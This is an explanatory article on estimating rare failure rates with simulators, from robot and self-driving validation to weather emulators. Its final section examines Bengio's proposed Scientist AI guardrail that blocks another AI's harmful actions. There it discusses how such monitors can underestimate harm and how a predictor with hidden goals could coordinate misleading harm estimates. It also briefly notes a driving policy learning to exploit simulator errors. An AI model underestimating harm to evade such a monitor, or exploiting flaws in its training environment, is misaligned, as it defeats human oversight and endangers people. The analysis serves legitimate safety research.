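Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, using 60 pairs of real and simulated trials. For one control program, the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated tasks narrowed the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed by over a quarter. In another test, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation didn't help.

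The variance shows why extra simulation stops helping:

variance of the estimate = (variance of s)/N + (variance of y − s)/n

More simulated tasks reduce only the first term. In one test, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000 of them.

The same formula applies to rare failures if each failure is scored as 1 and each success as 0. Let a be the probability that the real trial fails and its paired simulation succeeds, and b the probability of the reverse. The correction has mean a − b, which equals p_real − p, and its variance over n pairs is about (a + b)/n. Suppose p_real is one in a million, and the simulator predicts nine real failures out of ten and never gives a false alarm. Then a is 10⁻⁷, and a relative error of 10% takes ten million pairs, compared with 100 million trials without the simulator. Even with such an excellent simulator, that is far too many real trials to carry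 out.

Pairing is often impossible, because the real trials may have used an older version of the software or conditions that nobody can reconstruct. *Sim2Val* (2025) still needs pairs, but it trains a function to predict the real result from the simulated result and features of the scenario. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for pairs by training a neural network on data from other simulators, places and software versions. The network's prediction replaces s, and a separate set of real trials supplies the correction. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4%, so at best about 62 real trials gave the same precision as 100.

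### Betting on the next real trial

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators only to decide how to bet on real outcomes. Their method tests every possible value μ of the real failure probability by imagining a gambler who bets against it, starting with a wealth of 1. Before each real trial the gambler chooses a stake λ, which is negative if failures seem rarer than μ. The outcome y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and then

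new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(y − μ)]

If μ is correct, the gambler's wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The method therefore rejects any μ for which the wealth has reached 20, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval.

The stake comes from a bank of simulators. If m is their average prediction and v their average variance, the stake is

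λ = κ(m − μ)/(v + (m − μ)²)

where κ, at most 1, sets how boldly to bet, and further limits keep the wealth positive. After each real trial, the method gives more weight to the simulators that predicted the outcomes best. Bad simulators lead to bad bets and a wide interval, but the interval is still valid. This requires only that the real trials are independent draws from the conditions of interest, that the outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and that the gambler sets each stake before seeing the result. The tester can also stop at any time.

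In tests on artificial data and real robots, the intervals were about 52% narrower than those of other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials. The gain is much smaller for rare failures. The stake cannot go below −1/(1 − μ), so each success multiplies the wealth by at most 1/(1 − μ). After n successes and no failures, the wealth can reach 20 only if (1 − μ)ⁿ is 0.05 or less, which is the condition behind the 3/N rule. So even a perfect simulator can't reduce the upper bound below about 3/n.

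### Mapping the gap state by state

A single number for the gap hides where the simulator goes wrong. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, instead calculate a limit γ for every state x and control input u. It applies to the difference between a simple mathematical model's prediction of the next state and the average next state in a detailed simulator:

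|average next state in the simulator − next state in the model| ≤ γ(x, u)

γ(x, u) = Lε + h(x, u) + δ

Here h is a function fitted to the differences at sampled states, ε is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest sample, L limits how fast the quantities can change between samples, and δ allows for noise in the averages. The method assumes that such an L exists and that the variance of the simulator's randomness is bounded. Sangeerth and colleagues estimated L and the variance bound from data.

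Sangeerth and colleagues used γ to design a controller for a small wheeled robot. A controller based on an earlier gap function, which ignored the simulator's randomness, led to 44 collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, while the new one led to none. However, the gap is between two models. They assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality and leave measurements on real robots to future work. The guarantee also covers only the average path, whereas rare failures mostly come from unusual departures from it.

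### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Another approach is to test whether the simulator gives the right failure rate before relying on it. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, call their criterion Risk Estimation Fidelity. A simulator meets it if its estimated failure rate is probably close to the rate estimated from real tests:

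P(|simulated estimate − real estimate| < ε) > 1 − α

The tester chooses the tolerance ε and the error rate α (not the same as Vincent and colleagues' gap α). In Zhao and colleagues' example, a failure is a near miss, ε is 2 percentage points and the required probability is 95%. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%.

| Simulated test | Near misses | Rate | Probability of being within 2 points |
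|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator, 2,000 runs | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Same simulator, 4,000 runs | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator, 2,000 runs | 58 | 2.9% | 95% |

Only the improved simulator passes, by a small margin. The tester then runs it 50,000 times and estimates, with 95% confidence, that the simulator's near-miss rate is between 2.69% and 2.98%. The 500 road scenarios alone put the real rate between about 1.8% and 5%, a much wider range.

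Zhao and colleagues warn that when failures are very rare, a small real sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that also underestimates the failure rate may then pass the test. If the real failure rate is one in a thousand, 500 road scenarios have a 61% chance of containing no failure. A simulator that never produces a failure would then match the real estimate exactly. Failing the test is good evidence of a problem with the simulator or the sample, but a simulator that passes still needs further evidence, such as checks on its physics. The simulated and real failures can also be quite different even when their rates match.

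### What can 500 real trials show?

Suppose an engineer makes 500 paired trials, and each real trial has the same outcome as its simulated twin. If d is the probability that a pair disagrees, the 3/N rule gives a 95% upper bound on d of 0.006. Every real failure that the simulator misses is a disagreement, so

p_real ≤ p + d

If the simulator puts p at one in a million, the 95% upper bound on p_real is still about 0.006, or 6,000 times the simulated value. Reducing the bound on d to one in a million would take three million pairs with no disagreement. Without any simulator, the same number of failure-free real trials would bound p_real at one in a million.

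The engineer can do better by choosing which trials to run. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes false alarms, which are simulated failures that don't happen in reality, from real failures that the simulator misses, which create false confidence. False alarms are easy to measure. If the engineer recreates 100 randomly chosen simulated failures on a test track and 80 of them happen again, about 80% of the simulated failure probability is real. Missed failures are much harder to measure, because they are among the 999,999 scenarios in a million that end safely in simulation.

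Assuming where the missed failures lie can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose they all lie among the 0.1% of scenarios that the simulator scores as most dangerous. Then 500 paired trials drawn from that group, with no disagreement, limit their total probability to 0.001 × 0.006, or six in a million. About 3,000 trials would reduce the limit to one in a million. But the assumption fails for any danger that the simulator leaves out. For example, a simulator without sun glare might give a low danger score to a scenario in which glare would blind the real car's camera.

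### Checking the early levels of splitting

Multilevel splitting offers another way to use real data, because it divides a rare failure into steps, and the early steps are common. Suppose a car's simulator uses six levels of decreasing time to collision, the last being a crash, and gives a 0.1 chance of getting from each level to the next. The table shows how well 10,000 recorded road scenarios could check each of these probabilities if the simulator were right.

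| Level | Simulated probability | Real scenarios expected | Relative error of the measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 9% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 30% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | Too few scenarios |
| Crash | 1 in a million | 0.01 | Too few scenarios |

The records are enough to check the first two factors well and the third roughly, but the last three are extrapolated. If each of those three were really 0.2, the crash probability would be eight times higher, but the records would differ only in having about two scenarios at level 4 instead of one. Ten scenarios that reach level 3 without a crash show only that fewer than 26% of such scenarios end in one, whereas the simulator's figure is 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of recorded scenarios makes one more factor measurable.

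A simulator can produce near misses at about the right rate and still get the crash rate wrong. Suppose one scenario in 1,000 leads to a near miss, and one near miss in 1,000 ordinarily becomes a crash. Suppose also that in 1% of near misses the car has failed to detect an obstacle, and half of these become crashes. These cases raise the crash probability from one in a million to about six in a million. A simulator that omits them gets the near-miss rate wrong by only 1%, and detecting that difference takes more than 10,000 real near misses. The engineer should therefore also compare what happens in real and simulated near misses, including the speeds, the weather and what the car detected.

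Engineers can test the later levels on a track by using a real car and soft or virtual obstacles to recreate some of the states that splitting saves at each level. A thousand trials from level 5 would measure the last factor to within about 9%. The measured factor can then replace the simulator's, but the starting states still come from the simulator. If real cars reach level 5 at higher speeds than simulated ones, the measured factor will be wrong for real traffic.

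### Testing the parts

Some failures require several parts to fail together. Suppose a car hits an obstacle only if its camera and its radar both miss it, and each sensor misses it once in 1,000 scenarios. Measuring each miss rate to within 10% takes about 100,000 tests, or 200,000 for both sensors. If the sensors fail independently, multiplying the two rates gives a crash probability of one in a million. Measuring that probability directly to within 10% would take about 100 million tests of the whole car.

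This reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently. If weather blinds both sensors in one scenario in 10,000, the crash probability is about 100 times higher, but this can't be detected from their separate failure rates. The openpilot crash in sunlight was similar, because the fault lay in how the planning software used the vision system's output.

Tests can also mix real and simulated parts, for example by connecting a real car's computer to simulated sensors. Lambertenghi and colleagues list six components that can be real or simulated: the road and weather, other road users, sensing, localisation, steering and braking, and the driving computer. Only 61 of the 235 studies they reviewed measured more than one of the following: sensor data, system behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcome. They add that measuring several still does not show which differences change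 a test's result.

### Using earlier evidence

An engineer may have good reasons to trust a system before testing it, such as a long record with a similar design. In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer expresses those reasons as a few limited beliefs instead of a full prior distribution. The result is the lowest confidence given by any prior that fits those beliefs.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that p_real is at most one in ten million, and has no other beliefs about it. For the claim that p_real is at most one in a million, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 10⁻⁷ and the rest just above 10⁻⁶. After n real trials without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

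0.9(1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ]

With the prior belief, confidence reaches 95% after about 830,000 trials, compared with three million without it. But the assessor was at least 90% sure of the claim before the first trial, so most of the confidence comes from the earlier evidence.

The amount of testing required can rise sharply if failures occur. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the method needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. But in a test with 43 deaths, it needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods compared.

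Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a car that has driven safely in winter and now needs approval for summer. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. With that confidence, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter evidence grows. They suggest using the same reasoning to link simulation and reality, if an assessor can first establish that the real failure rate is probably no worse than the simulated one. They leave how to establish this to future work.

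Correcting a simulated probability with real-world tests also depends on the quality of the test records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides when a car should intervene to avoid danger. If the records count the software's mistakes without separating missed dangers from false alarms, even an analysis that appears cautious can give dangerously optimistic results. It can also be hard to tell whether an intervention was a mistake. When the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened without braking, usually by simulating it.

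## What happens when the simulator is itself a learned model?

Engineers write most simulators by hand, from equations. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on records of how real situations unfolded. Its main attraction is speed, which lets an analyst run many more simulations. AI weather models, for example, run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, according to *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). But the records contain few rare events, so the network may be least accurate in the situations that importance sampling and multilevel splitting make it simulate most often.

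### What do the methods need from a neural network?

For subset simulation, the analyst only has to control the random numbers that go into the network. Importance sampling also requires the ratio of their probabilities under the original and sampling distributions. Splitting requires a simulator state that the analyst can save and restart from with fresh random numbers.

A language model meets all these needs. Diffusion models, which can generate images, weather maps and traffic, take more work. Their developers add noise to real examples and train a network to remove it. To generate a new example, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Some versions also add a little fresh noise at each step.

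The probability of a finished weather map is very hard to calculate, but importance sampling can do without it. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, steer a climate emulator (a fast learned copy of a climate model) towards an extreme event by adding a small push at each step. If the push moves a number by a standard deviations and the fresh noise is ε, the step multiplies the run's weight by

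e^(−aε − a²/2)

With a = 5, this is the weight from the worked example. For a whole map, the exponent is a sum over its numbers. The formula holds only if the push leaves the spread of the noise unchanged, which rules out some of the more accurate samplers. The weights could degenerate over hundreds of steps, so Subedi and colleagues copy the heavily weighted samples and drop the light ones along the way, much as splitting does.

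Other diffusion samplers draw noise only at the start and then follow a path determined by that noise. If a push bends the path, the analyst has to calculate how much the space stretches along it, once with the push and once without. Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) did this for tropical cyclones in *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, and each weighted sample took 33 times as much computing as an ordinary one.

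Many weather emulators step forward six hours at a time, so saving a state is easy. But if the emulator has no randomness, every copy of a saved state produces the same weather, so the analyst has to disturb each copy slightly.

| Learned simulator | Source of the importance weights | Where splitting can restart a run |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Token probabilities | After any token |
| Normalising flow | Density of each output | Nowhere, if it produces the whole output at once |
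| Diffusion model, noise at every step | The formula above | After any step |
| Diffusion model, noise only at the start | Stretching along the path | After any step, if the analyst adds noise |
| Emulator without randomness | Probabilities of the starting states | After any time step, with a small disturbance |

### Missing failures and false ones

Suppose an event has a real probability q and the model gives it probability m, both small. Training usually reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between reality and the model, or something close to it. The event adds about

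q ln(q/m) + m − q

to that divergence. If q is one in a million, a model that makes the event a thousand times too rare adds 0.000006, and one that makes it a thousand times too common adds 0.001. Both are likely to be tiny compared with the model's errors on ordinary weather, so training may leave them in place. If the training data contain no example of the event, setting m to zero costs nothing at all.

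Suppose a system has two standard normal inputs and fails when the first exceeds 5, so p is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. A network trained on a million records is right almost everywhere, but it also produces a failure whenever the second input is below −4.5. Only about three of the million records come from that region, too few to influence the fit much. The network's failure probability is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, about 13 times the real value, and 92% of the failures that a sampler collects are false.

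Now suppose the network's score also levels off below the threshold at high values of the first input, because its training data contained almost none. Every real failure disappears from the simulation, yet the estimate falls by only 8%. An engineer who inspects the failing runs may notice the false failures, but won't find the missing real ones in any run.

A search for a single failure is even more easily misled than an estimate. A region of false failures with a probability of 10⁻¹² barely changes the estimate, but a search that follows the gradient of the score can go straight to it. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used such a search to make small changes to the weather from which Hurricane Fiona developed in 2022. In their weather model, Fiona followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012, but Fiona's central pressure was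 more than 20 hectopascals lower. Such a storm is useful for emergency planning only if it is physically possible.

### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Sun and colleagues tested how FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, handles events absent from its training data. They trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. From one copy of the 1979–2015 data, they removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data and almost all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. As a control, they removed the same amount at random from another copy but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting states for each storm.

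For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the networks trained on the full data and from the control networks fell below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones forecast pressures above 980. When they started from storms already stronger than any in their training data, they forecast weakening. Yet they did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

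Across all 20 storms, a few of these networks' forecasts did reach 970 hectopascals, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. An analyst who counted every pressure below 970 as a Category 5 storm would have counted only false positives.

Networks trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better on that ocean's storms than networks trained without strong storms from any ocean. FourCastNet trained without strong Western Pacific storms still matched the fully trained version on three of the 13 storms in that region. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, probably because they form differently. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines a similar transfer between regions in AI forecasts of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

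Newer models are much better at forecasting cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three of them with the leading European physics-based forecasts on 178 storms. The best, FGN, predicted position more accurately than the European forecasts for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they scored, though its peak winds were still too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a model trained partly on a dedicated cyclone database predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. Learned models therefore don't have to underestimate winds, but a database of past cyclones has no examples of storms stronger than any on record.

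Emulators show a similar weakness with heat. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) tested six emulators on forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead. They beat physics-based systems on several standard measures but generally missed more heat extremes than the European model did, largely because many of them smooth out the peaks.

### Can an emulator estimate how often extremes occur?

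A model can forecast next week's weather well and still get the long-run frequency of extremes wrong. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) showed this with PlaSim, a physics-based climate model simple enough to run 50,000 times for reference. They trained an emulator on 100 years of PlaSim's weather. When they ran the emulator 50,000 times, it gave the wrong frequency even for heat waves that occur about once a decade.

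They then used the same emulator only as a score function for splitting. They started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July. After 20 days, and then every five days until 1 August, the emulator made 100 quick forecasts from each run. Each run's score was the average forecast temperature for the first week of August. The algorithm copied runs with high scores, dropped those with low scores and adjusted the weights.

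Splitting with a score from the emulator gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, over both France and the American Midwest. Splitting with the usual score, the current temperature, did not get beyond heat waves of about once in 100 years. The emulator's bias did not affect the average estimate, because PlaSim produced all the weather. PlaSim's own errors remain, and Lancelin and colleagues did not test how well its extremes match real ones.

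The reported savings in computation exceed a hundredfold for some 10,000-year heat waves, but they don't account for running the emulator. Leaving that out is reasonable for a full climate model, which is far slower. Here the emulator was only about ten times faster than PlaSim and made 100 forecasts at a time, so including it would remove much of the gain.

Subedi and colleagues instead counted extremes that the emulator itself produced. They estimated the probability of an unusually hot and dry July in the Pacific Northwest, at three levels of severity:

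| Probability | Average estimate divided by reference | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.97 | 9 times |
| 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 47 times |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 | 1,413 times |

The reference estimate came from about ten million plain samples from the same emulator, so the comparison measures only the sampling error. In a simpler test problem, removing the noise in a limited number of steps biased the probability. The bias grew as the event became rarer and shrank with more steps.

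Manshausen and colleagues could compare their emulator with real weather because they chose a more common event, a cyclone near Miami in September. By their strictest definition, 4,677 plain samples contained six cyclones and gave a relative error of 41%, while the same number of steered samples contained 38 cyclones and gave a relative error of 34%. Plain sampling could reach 34% with about 1.5 times as many samples, which would take much less computation than steering, since each steered sample takes 33 times as much as a plain one.

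Both estimates agreed with the ERA5 record for 1980 to 2018. But snapshots of the emulator from different points in training produced cyclones at different rates, so Manshausen and colleagues had to average the network's parameters from across training to improve its cyclone statistics. The averaging did not worsen the other climate statistics, so those statistics are a poor guide to which snapshot has the right cyclone rate. ERA5 is also a limited check on the estimates, because the emulator was trained partly on it and because it cannot be used to check events too rare to appear in it.

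Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, used an emulator trained on ERA5 to produce 10,560 years of weather, about 127 times the length of the record. They then fitted a tail distribution to the most extreme days at each place in the United States. When they used only about the 500 wettest days, the fitted rainfall for a 1,000-year or 10,000-year event closely matched the amount found by counting directly in the emulated years.

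The emulated rainfall often exceeded the highest values in ERA5. This shows that the emulator can produce rain heavier than the record, but not that it does so at the right rate. At 56% of locations, the fitted distribution had an upper limit, whereas earlier studies generally found heavy tails. Those studies had less data and had to include less extreme days, which may have distorted their results. The emulator may also smooth out the heaviest rain. More emulated years would not settle the question. Paciorek and Cooley call the emulator's resemblance to real weather a "critical assumption".

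### Do driving simulators estimate rates?

Papers on two recent generative driving simulators describe using them to find hard cases for training and testing. *World Engine* (2026) starts with a driving network trained on recorded trips and replays the recordings to find where the network would crash or leave the road. On public data, this picked out 5,340 scenes. The system rebuilds each scene in three dimensions, uses a diffusion model to vary what the other road users do, and trains the network further on the results. It can steer the other cars towards a collision to create training examples, but it does not use the importance weights needed to turn those collisions into a rate.

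The further training is also a search, and it can exploit the simulator's mistakes. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, the network may learn to cut in. World Engine limits this by mixing real recordings into the training and penalising large departures from the network's original driving.

A version for production cars was first trained on about 80,000 hours of driving. The extra training then reduced its simulated collisions by up to 45.5%. On the road, the car drove 200 kilometres without a human taking over. By the 3/N rule, this shows only that takeovers happen less than about once every 67 kilometres.

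Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Engineers can describe a scene in words, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, and the simulator produces matching camera and laser-scanner data. Waymo presents the simulator as a way to prepare its cars for rare situations and as a tougher safety benchmark, but gives no rates for the events the simulator generates.

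Scenes generated on request can at best show how often a car crashes once the situation has arisen. Suppose a car crashes in 2% of simulated encounters with furniture falling off a truck, and such an encounter occurs once in ten million miles. These encounters add two crashes per billion miles. The simulator can provide the 2%, but the encounter rate has to come from records of real driving. The videos used to train a general-purpose world model are a poor substitute for those records, because people are much more likely to film a tornado than an empty road.

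## Can a world model's own simulations validate its harm estimates?

One proposal for making AI safer is to use a learned world model to estimate the probability that each action another AI system is about to take would cause harm. Software would block the action if this harm estimate was too high. For serious harms, nobody can check the estimates by trying the action thousands of times. A possible substitute is to run the world model forward many times and count the harmful outcomes.

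### The proposal

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call their version Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a two-part system. A world model generates theories that could explain the observed data and gives each one a weight. A neural network called the inference machine then uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of an answer to any question. The system is designed to have no goals of its own and take no actions. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio described its core as a neural network that takes in a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

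By Bayes' rule, a theory's weight is proportional to its prior weight multiplied by the probability it gives to the observed data. The prior favours simple theories, and in the usual version it halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down.

Suppose an AI system that runs a chemical plant proposes to raise the pressure in a tank, and the harm in question is an explosion. If theory i has weight wᵢ and gives an explosion probability of hᵢ, then

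harm estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites the aviation standard of keeping the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours. It says AI researchers are still far from quantifying risks that precisely.

### The weights on the theories decide the answer

Suppose one theory, with a weight of 0.001, is that a safety valve sticks at high pressure. The probability of an explosion is 0.1 under this theory and 10⁻⁹ under each of the others. The valve theory alone contributes 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ to the harm estimate, so the estimate is at least that high however safe the action is under the other theories. Reducing the estimate to 10⁻⁶ requires reducing the valve theory's weight to about 10⁻⁵.

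A small difference in description length can produce a weight like 0.001. If the valve theory fits the data as well as a single rival but takes ten more bits to write down, its weight is about 1/1,024. But the number of bits depends on the language the theories are written in. If the language makes the two theories equally long, each has a weight of one half and the harm estimate is 0.05. If it makes the valve theory 20 bits longer, the estimate is about 10⁻⁷. More data would normally outweigh such differences, but not if the theories disagree only about events absent from the data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls the choice of language an important question and leaves it open.

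A computer also cannot evaluate every theory, so it has to sample them. If it draws 100 theories at random in proportion to their weights, it misses the valve theory 90% of the time, and in those cases it estimates the probability of harm at one in a billion.

### Bounds based on a cautious theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory. They assume that one of the candidate theories is true, but that we don't know which. If we averaged the theories' harm estimates, lower estimates from false theories could outweigh the true theory's estimate, so it is safer to use the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible.

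Their first bound applies when the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The analyst picks the theory with the largest wᵢhᵢ and uses its hᵢ as the bound. With enough data, the true theory has a larger weight than any other. If another theory still has a larger product wᵢhᵢ, its hᵢ must be larger than the true harm probability. The result does not specify how much data is enough.

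The second bound does not require independent observations, which matters because an AI system's actions change what it observes next. It relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. The analyst works as follows:

1. Choose a number α smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight.
2. Rank the theories by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of all the theories down to and including it.
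3. Take the highest harm probability among the theories kept.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability never exceeds this bound. The first step requires a guess, because nobody knows which theory is true or what its prior weight was. The table uses a prior weight of one in a million and δ = 5%, so α is just below 5 × 10⁻⁸. The table assumes only two theories, the valve theory and one that puts the explosion probability at one in a billion.

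| Weight of the valve theory | Harm estimate (average) | First bound | Second bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

Each bound stays at 0.1 until the valve theory's weight is extremely small, then drops by a factor of 100 million. A guardrail based on either bound would therefore block many harmless actions. A simpler bound in the same paper divides the largest wᵢhᵢ by δ times the true theory's prior weight. In the first row this gives 2,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

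Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested the bounds on a game with ten options, in which a reward above a certain threshold counts as an explosion and ends the game. Each game started with 1,024 equally weighted theories, always including the true one. With a small α, the guardrail based on the second bound rejected almost every option. With a large α, players often died, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of options that had a 50% chance of exploding. In this game, the guarantee applies only when α is below about 0.001. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one based on the plain average.

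Both bounds require exact weights and a list of theories that includes the true one. The paper shows what can happen when the true theory is missing, using a fair coin and two wrong theories, for example one that heads comes up 90% of the time and the other 10%. As the tosses accumulate, the weights swing back and forth forever, and each theory's weight repeatedly comes close to 1.

### The circularity argument

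Once training ends, the world model M is a fixed program. Let U be the random numbers used to run it. Any estimate from its simulations, whether by plain Monte Carlo, importance sampling or splitting, has the form

estimate = T(M, U)

The estimate is calculated only from simulations run in the world model M. Suppose training produces the same M in two worlds, but raising the pressure causes an explosion once in a billion times in world A and once in a thousand times in world B. The estimate then has the same distribution in both worlds, so if a test based on it approves the action 95% of the time in world A, it also approves it 95% of the time in world B. More runs or a better sampling method can't change this.

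The training data come from the real world, so M does carry some evidence about which world is real. Suppose the data include 100 cases of raised pressure, all without an explosion. The probability of this is almost 1 in world A and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%, in world B, so the data favour A by about 1.1 to 1. Simulated runs leave that ratio unchanged, because once M is fixed, every possible result T is equally likely in both worlds:

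P(T | M, A) / P(T | M, B) = 1

After a billion simulated runs, the evidence still favours A by only 1.1 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 takes about 3,000 real cases without an explosion, which is consistent with the 3/N rule.

Simulation can still extend experimental evidence to conditions nobody has tested. Running the bridge engineer's simulator does not produce new evidence about the world either, because it only works out what its equations imply. But engineers have tested those equations and the strength of steel in laboratories, and the simulator applies those results to an untested combination of conditions. A world model's runs can do the same where experiments support its parts. This is harder to arrange for a single large neural network, which has no separate equations to test.

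In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar limit. They define safety relative to the probabilities an ideal Bayesian would assign given the training data, which may differ from the real probabilities. They also say their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

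The paper's main theorem, which concerns hidden goals, bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many answers. The bound is small if dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and training does not favour them. In the paper's example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 10,000 of them to cause a certain harm. If each mistake had a probability of 1% and the mistakes were independent, the probability of making all of them would be 10^(−20,000). The 1% is illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

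A single hazard missing from the data could cause all 10,000 mistakes without any coordination. The theorem does not cover such honest errors. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, also says in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that the argument does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes.

### What do the simulated runs test?

Simulated runs can show that a model's own numbers are inconsistent. Suppose a world model's direct estimate of a plant's explosion probability is 10⁻⁸, but 100 of its ten million simulated runs contain an explosion. The simulated probability is then 10⁻⁵, with a relative error of 10%. If the direct estimate were right for these runs, they would contain 0.1 explosions on average. Chance can't explain the difference, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong about the real plant.

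A much smaller test would usually find the problem. With 300,000 runs, there is a 95% chance of at least one explosion if the simulated probability is 10⁻⁵, but only a 0.3% chance if it is 10⁻⁸. Confirming that the runs match a stated value of 10⁻⁸, with a relative error of 30%, would take 1.1 billion runs of plain Monte Carlo. Subset simulation would need about 26,000, by the usual formula with γ = 3 and independent levels.

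The check does not show which number is wrong. The network that outputs the probability may be inaccurate for rare events, or the runs may accumulate small errors over many steps. Both numbers could also be wrong, and the real probability could be one in a thousand. A cautious operator would use the higher number and have an engineer study the 100 simulated explosions. If all of them depended on something physically impossible, the error would be in the runs, but the engineer would need knowledge of physics from outside the model to recognize it.

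The 2026 design allows a similar comparison. Its predictor can answer directly, or it can average over possible explanations proposed by a component called the Explainer. For example, the Explainer might propose that a pressure sensor is faulty. If the predictor gives this a probability of 0.001, and gives an explosion a probability of 0.01 when the sensor is faulty, the overall probability of an explosion must be at least 10⁻⁵, so a direct answer of 10⁻⁸ would be inconsistent. But if the Explainer never proposes a faulty sensor, the comparison won't reveal the inconsistency. The predictor also supplies all the probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues (2026) describe the Explainer as "not an independent source of truth".

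Agreement between the stated and simulated values is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the training is designed to produce agreement. In the 2025 design, the inference machine learns from synthetic examples generated by the world model. If the world model leaves out sticking valves, the inference machine learns to leave them out too, and both give the same wrong answer.

### How consistent are today's language models?

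Existing language models often fail much easier consistency checks. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked models to draw random outcomes from a distribution described in the prompt. For a coin with a 0.005 probability of heads, a small model gave heads a probability of 0.678, about 136 times the correct value. The same model could correctly state the type and parameters of at least 90% of the distributions in each of five common families. Larger models without special training did no better at drawing from them. Training the small model on this task reduced its probability of heads to 0.041, about eight times the correct value.

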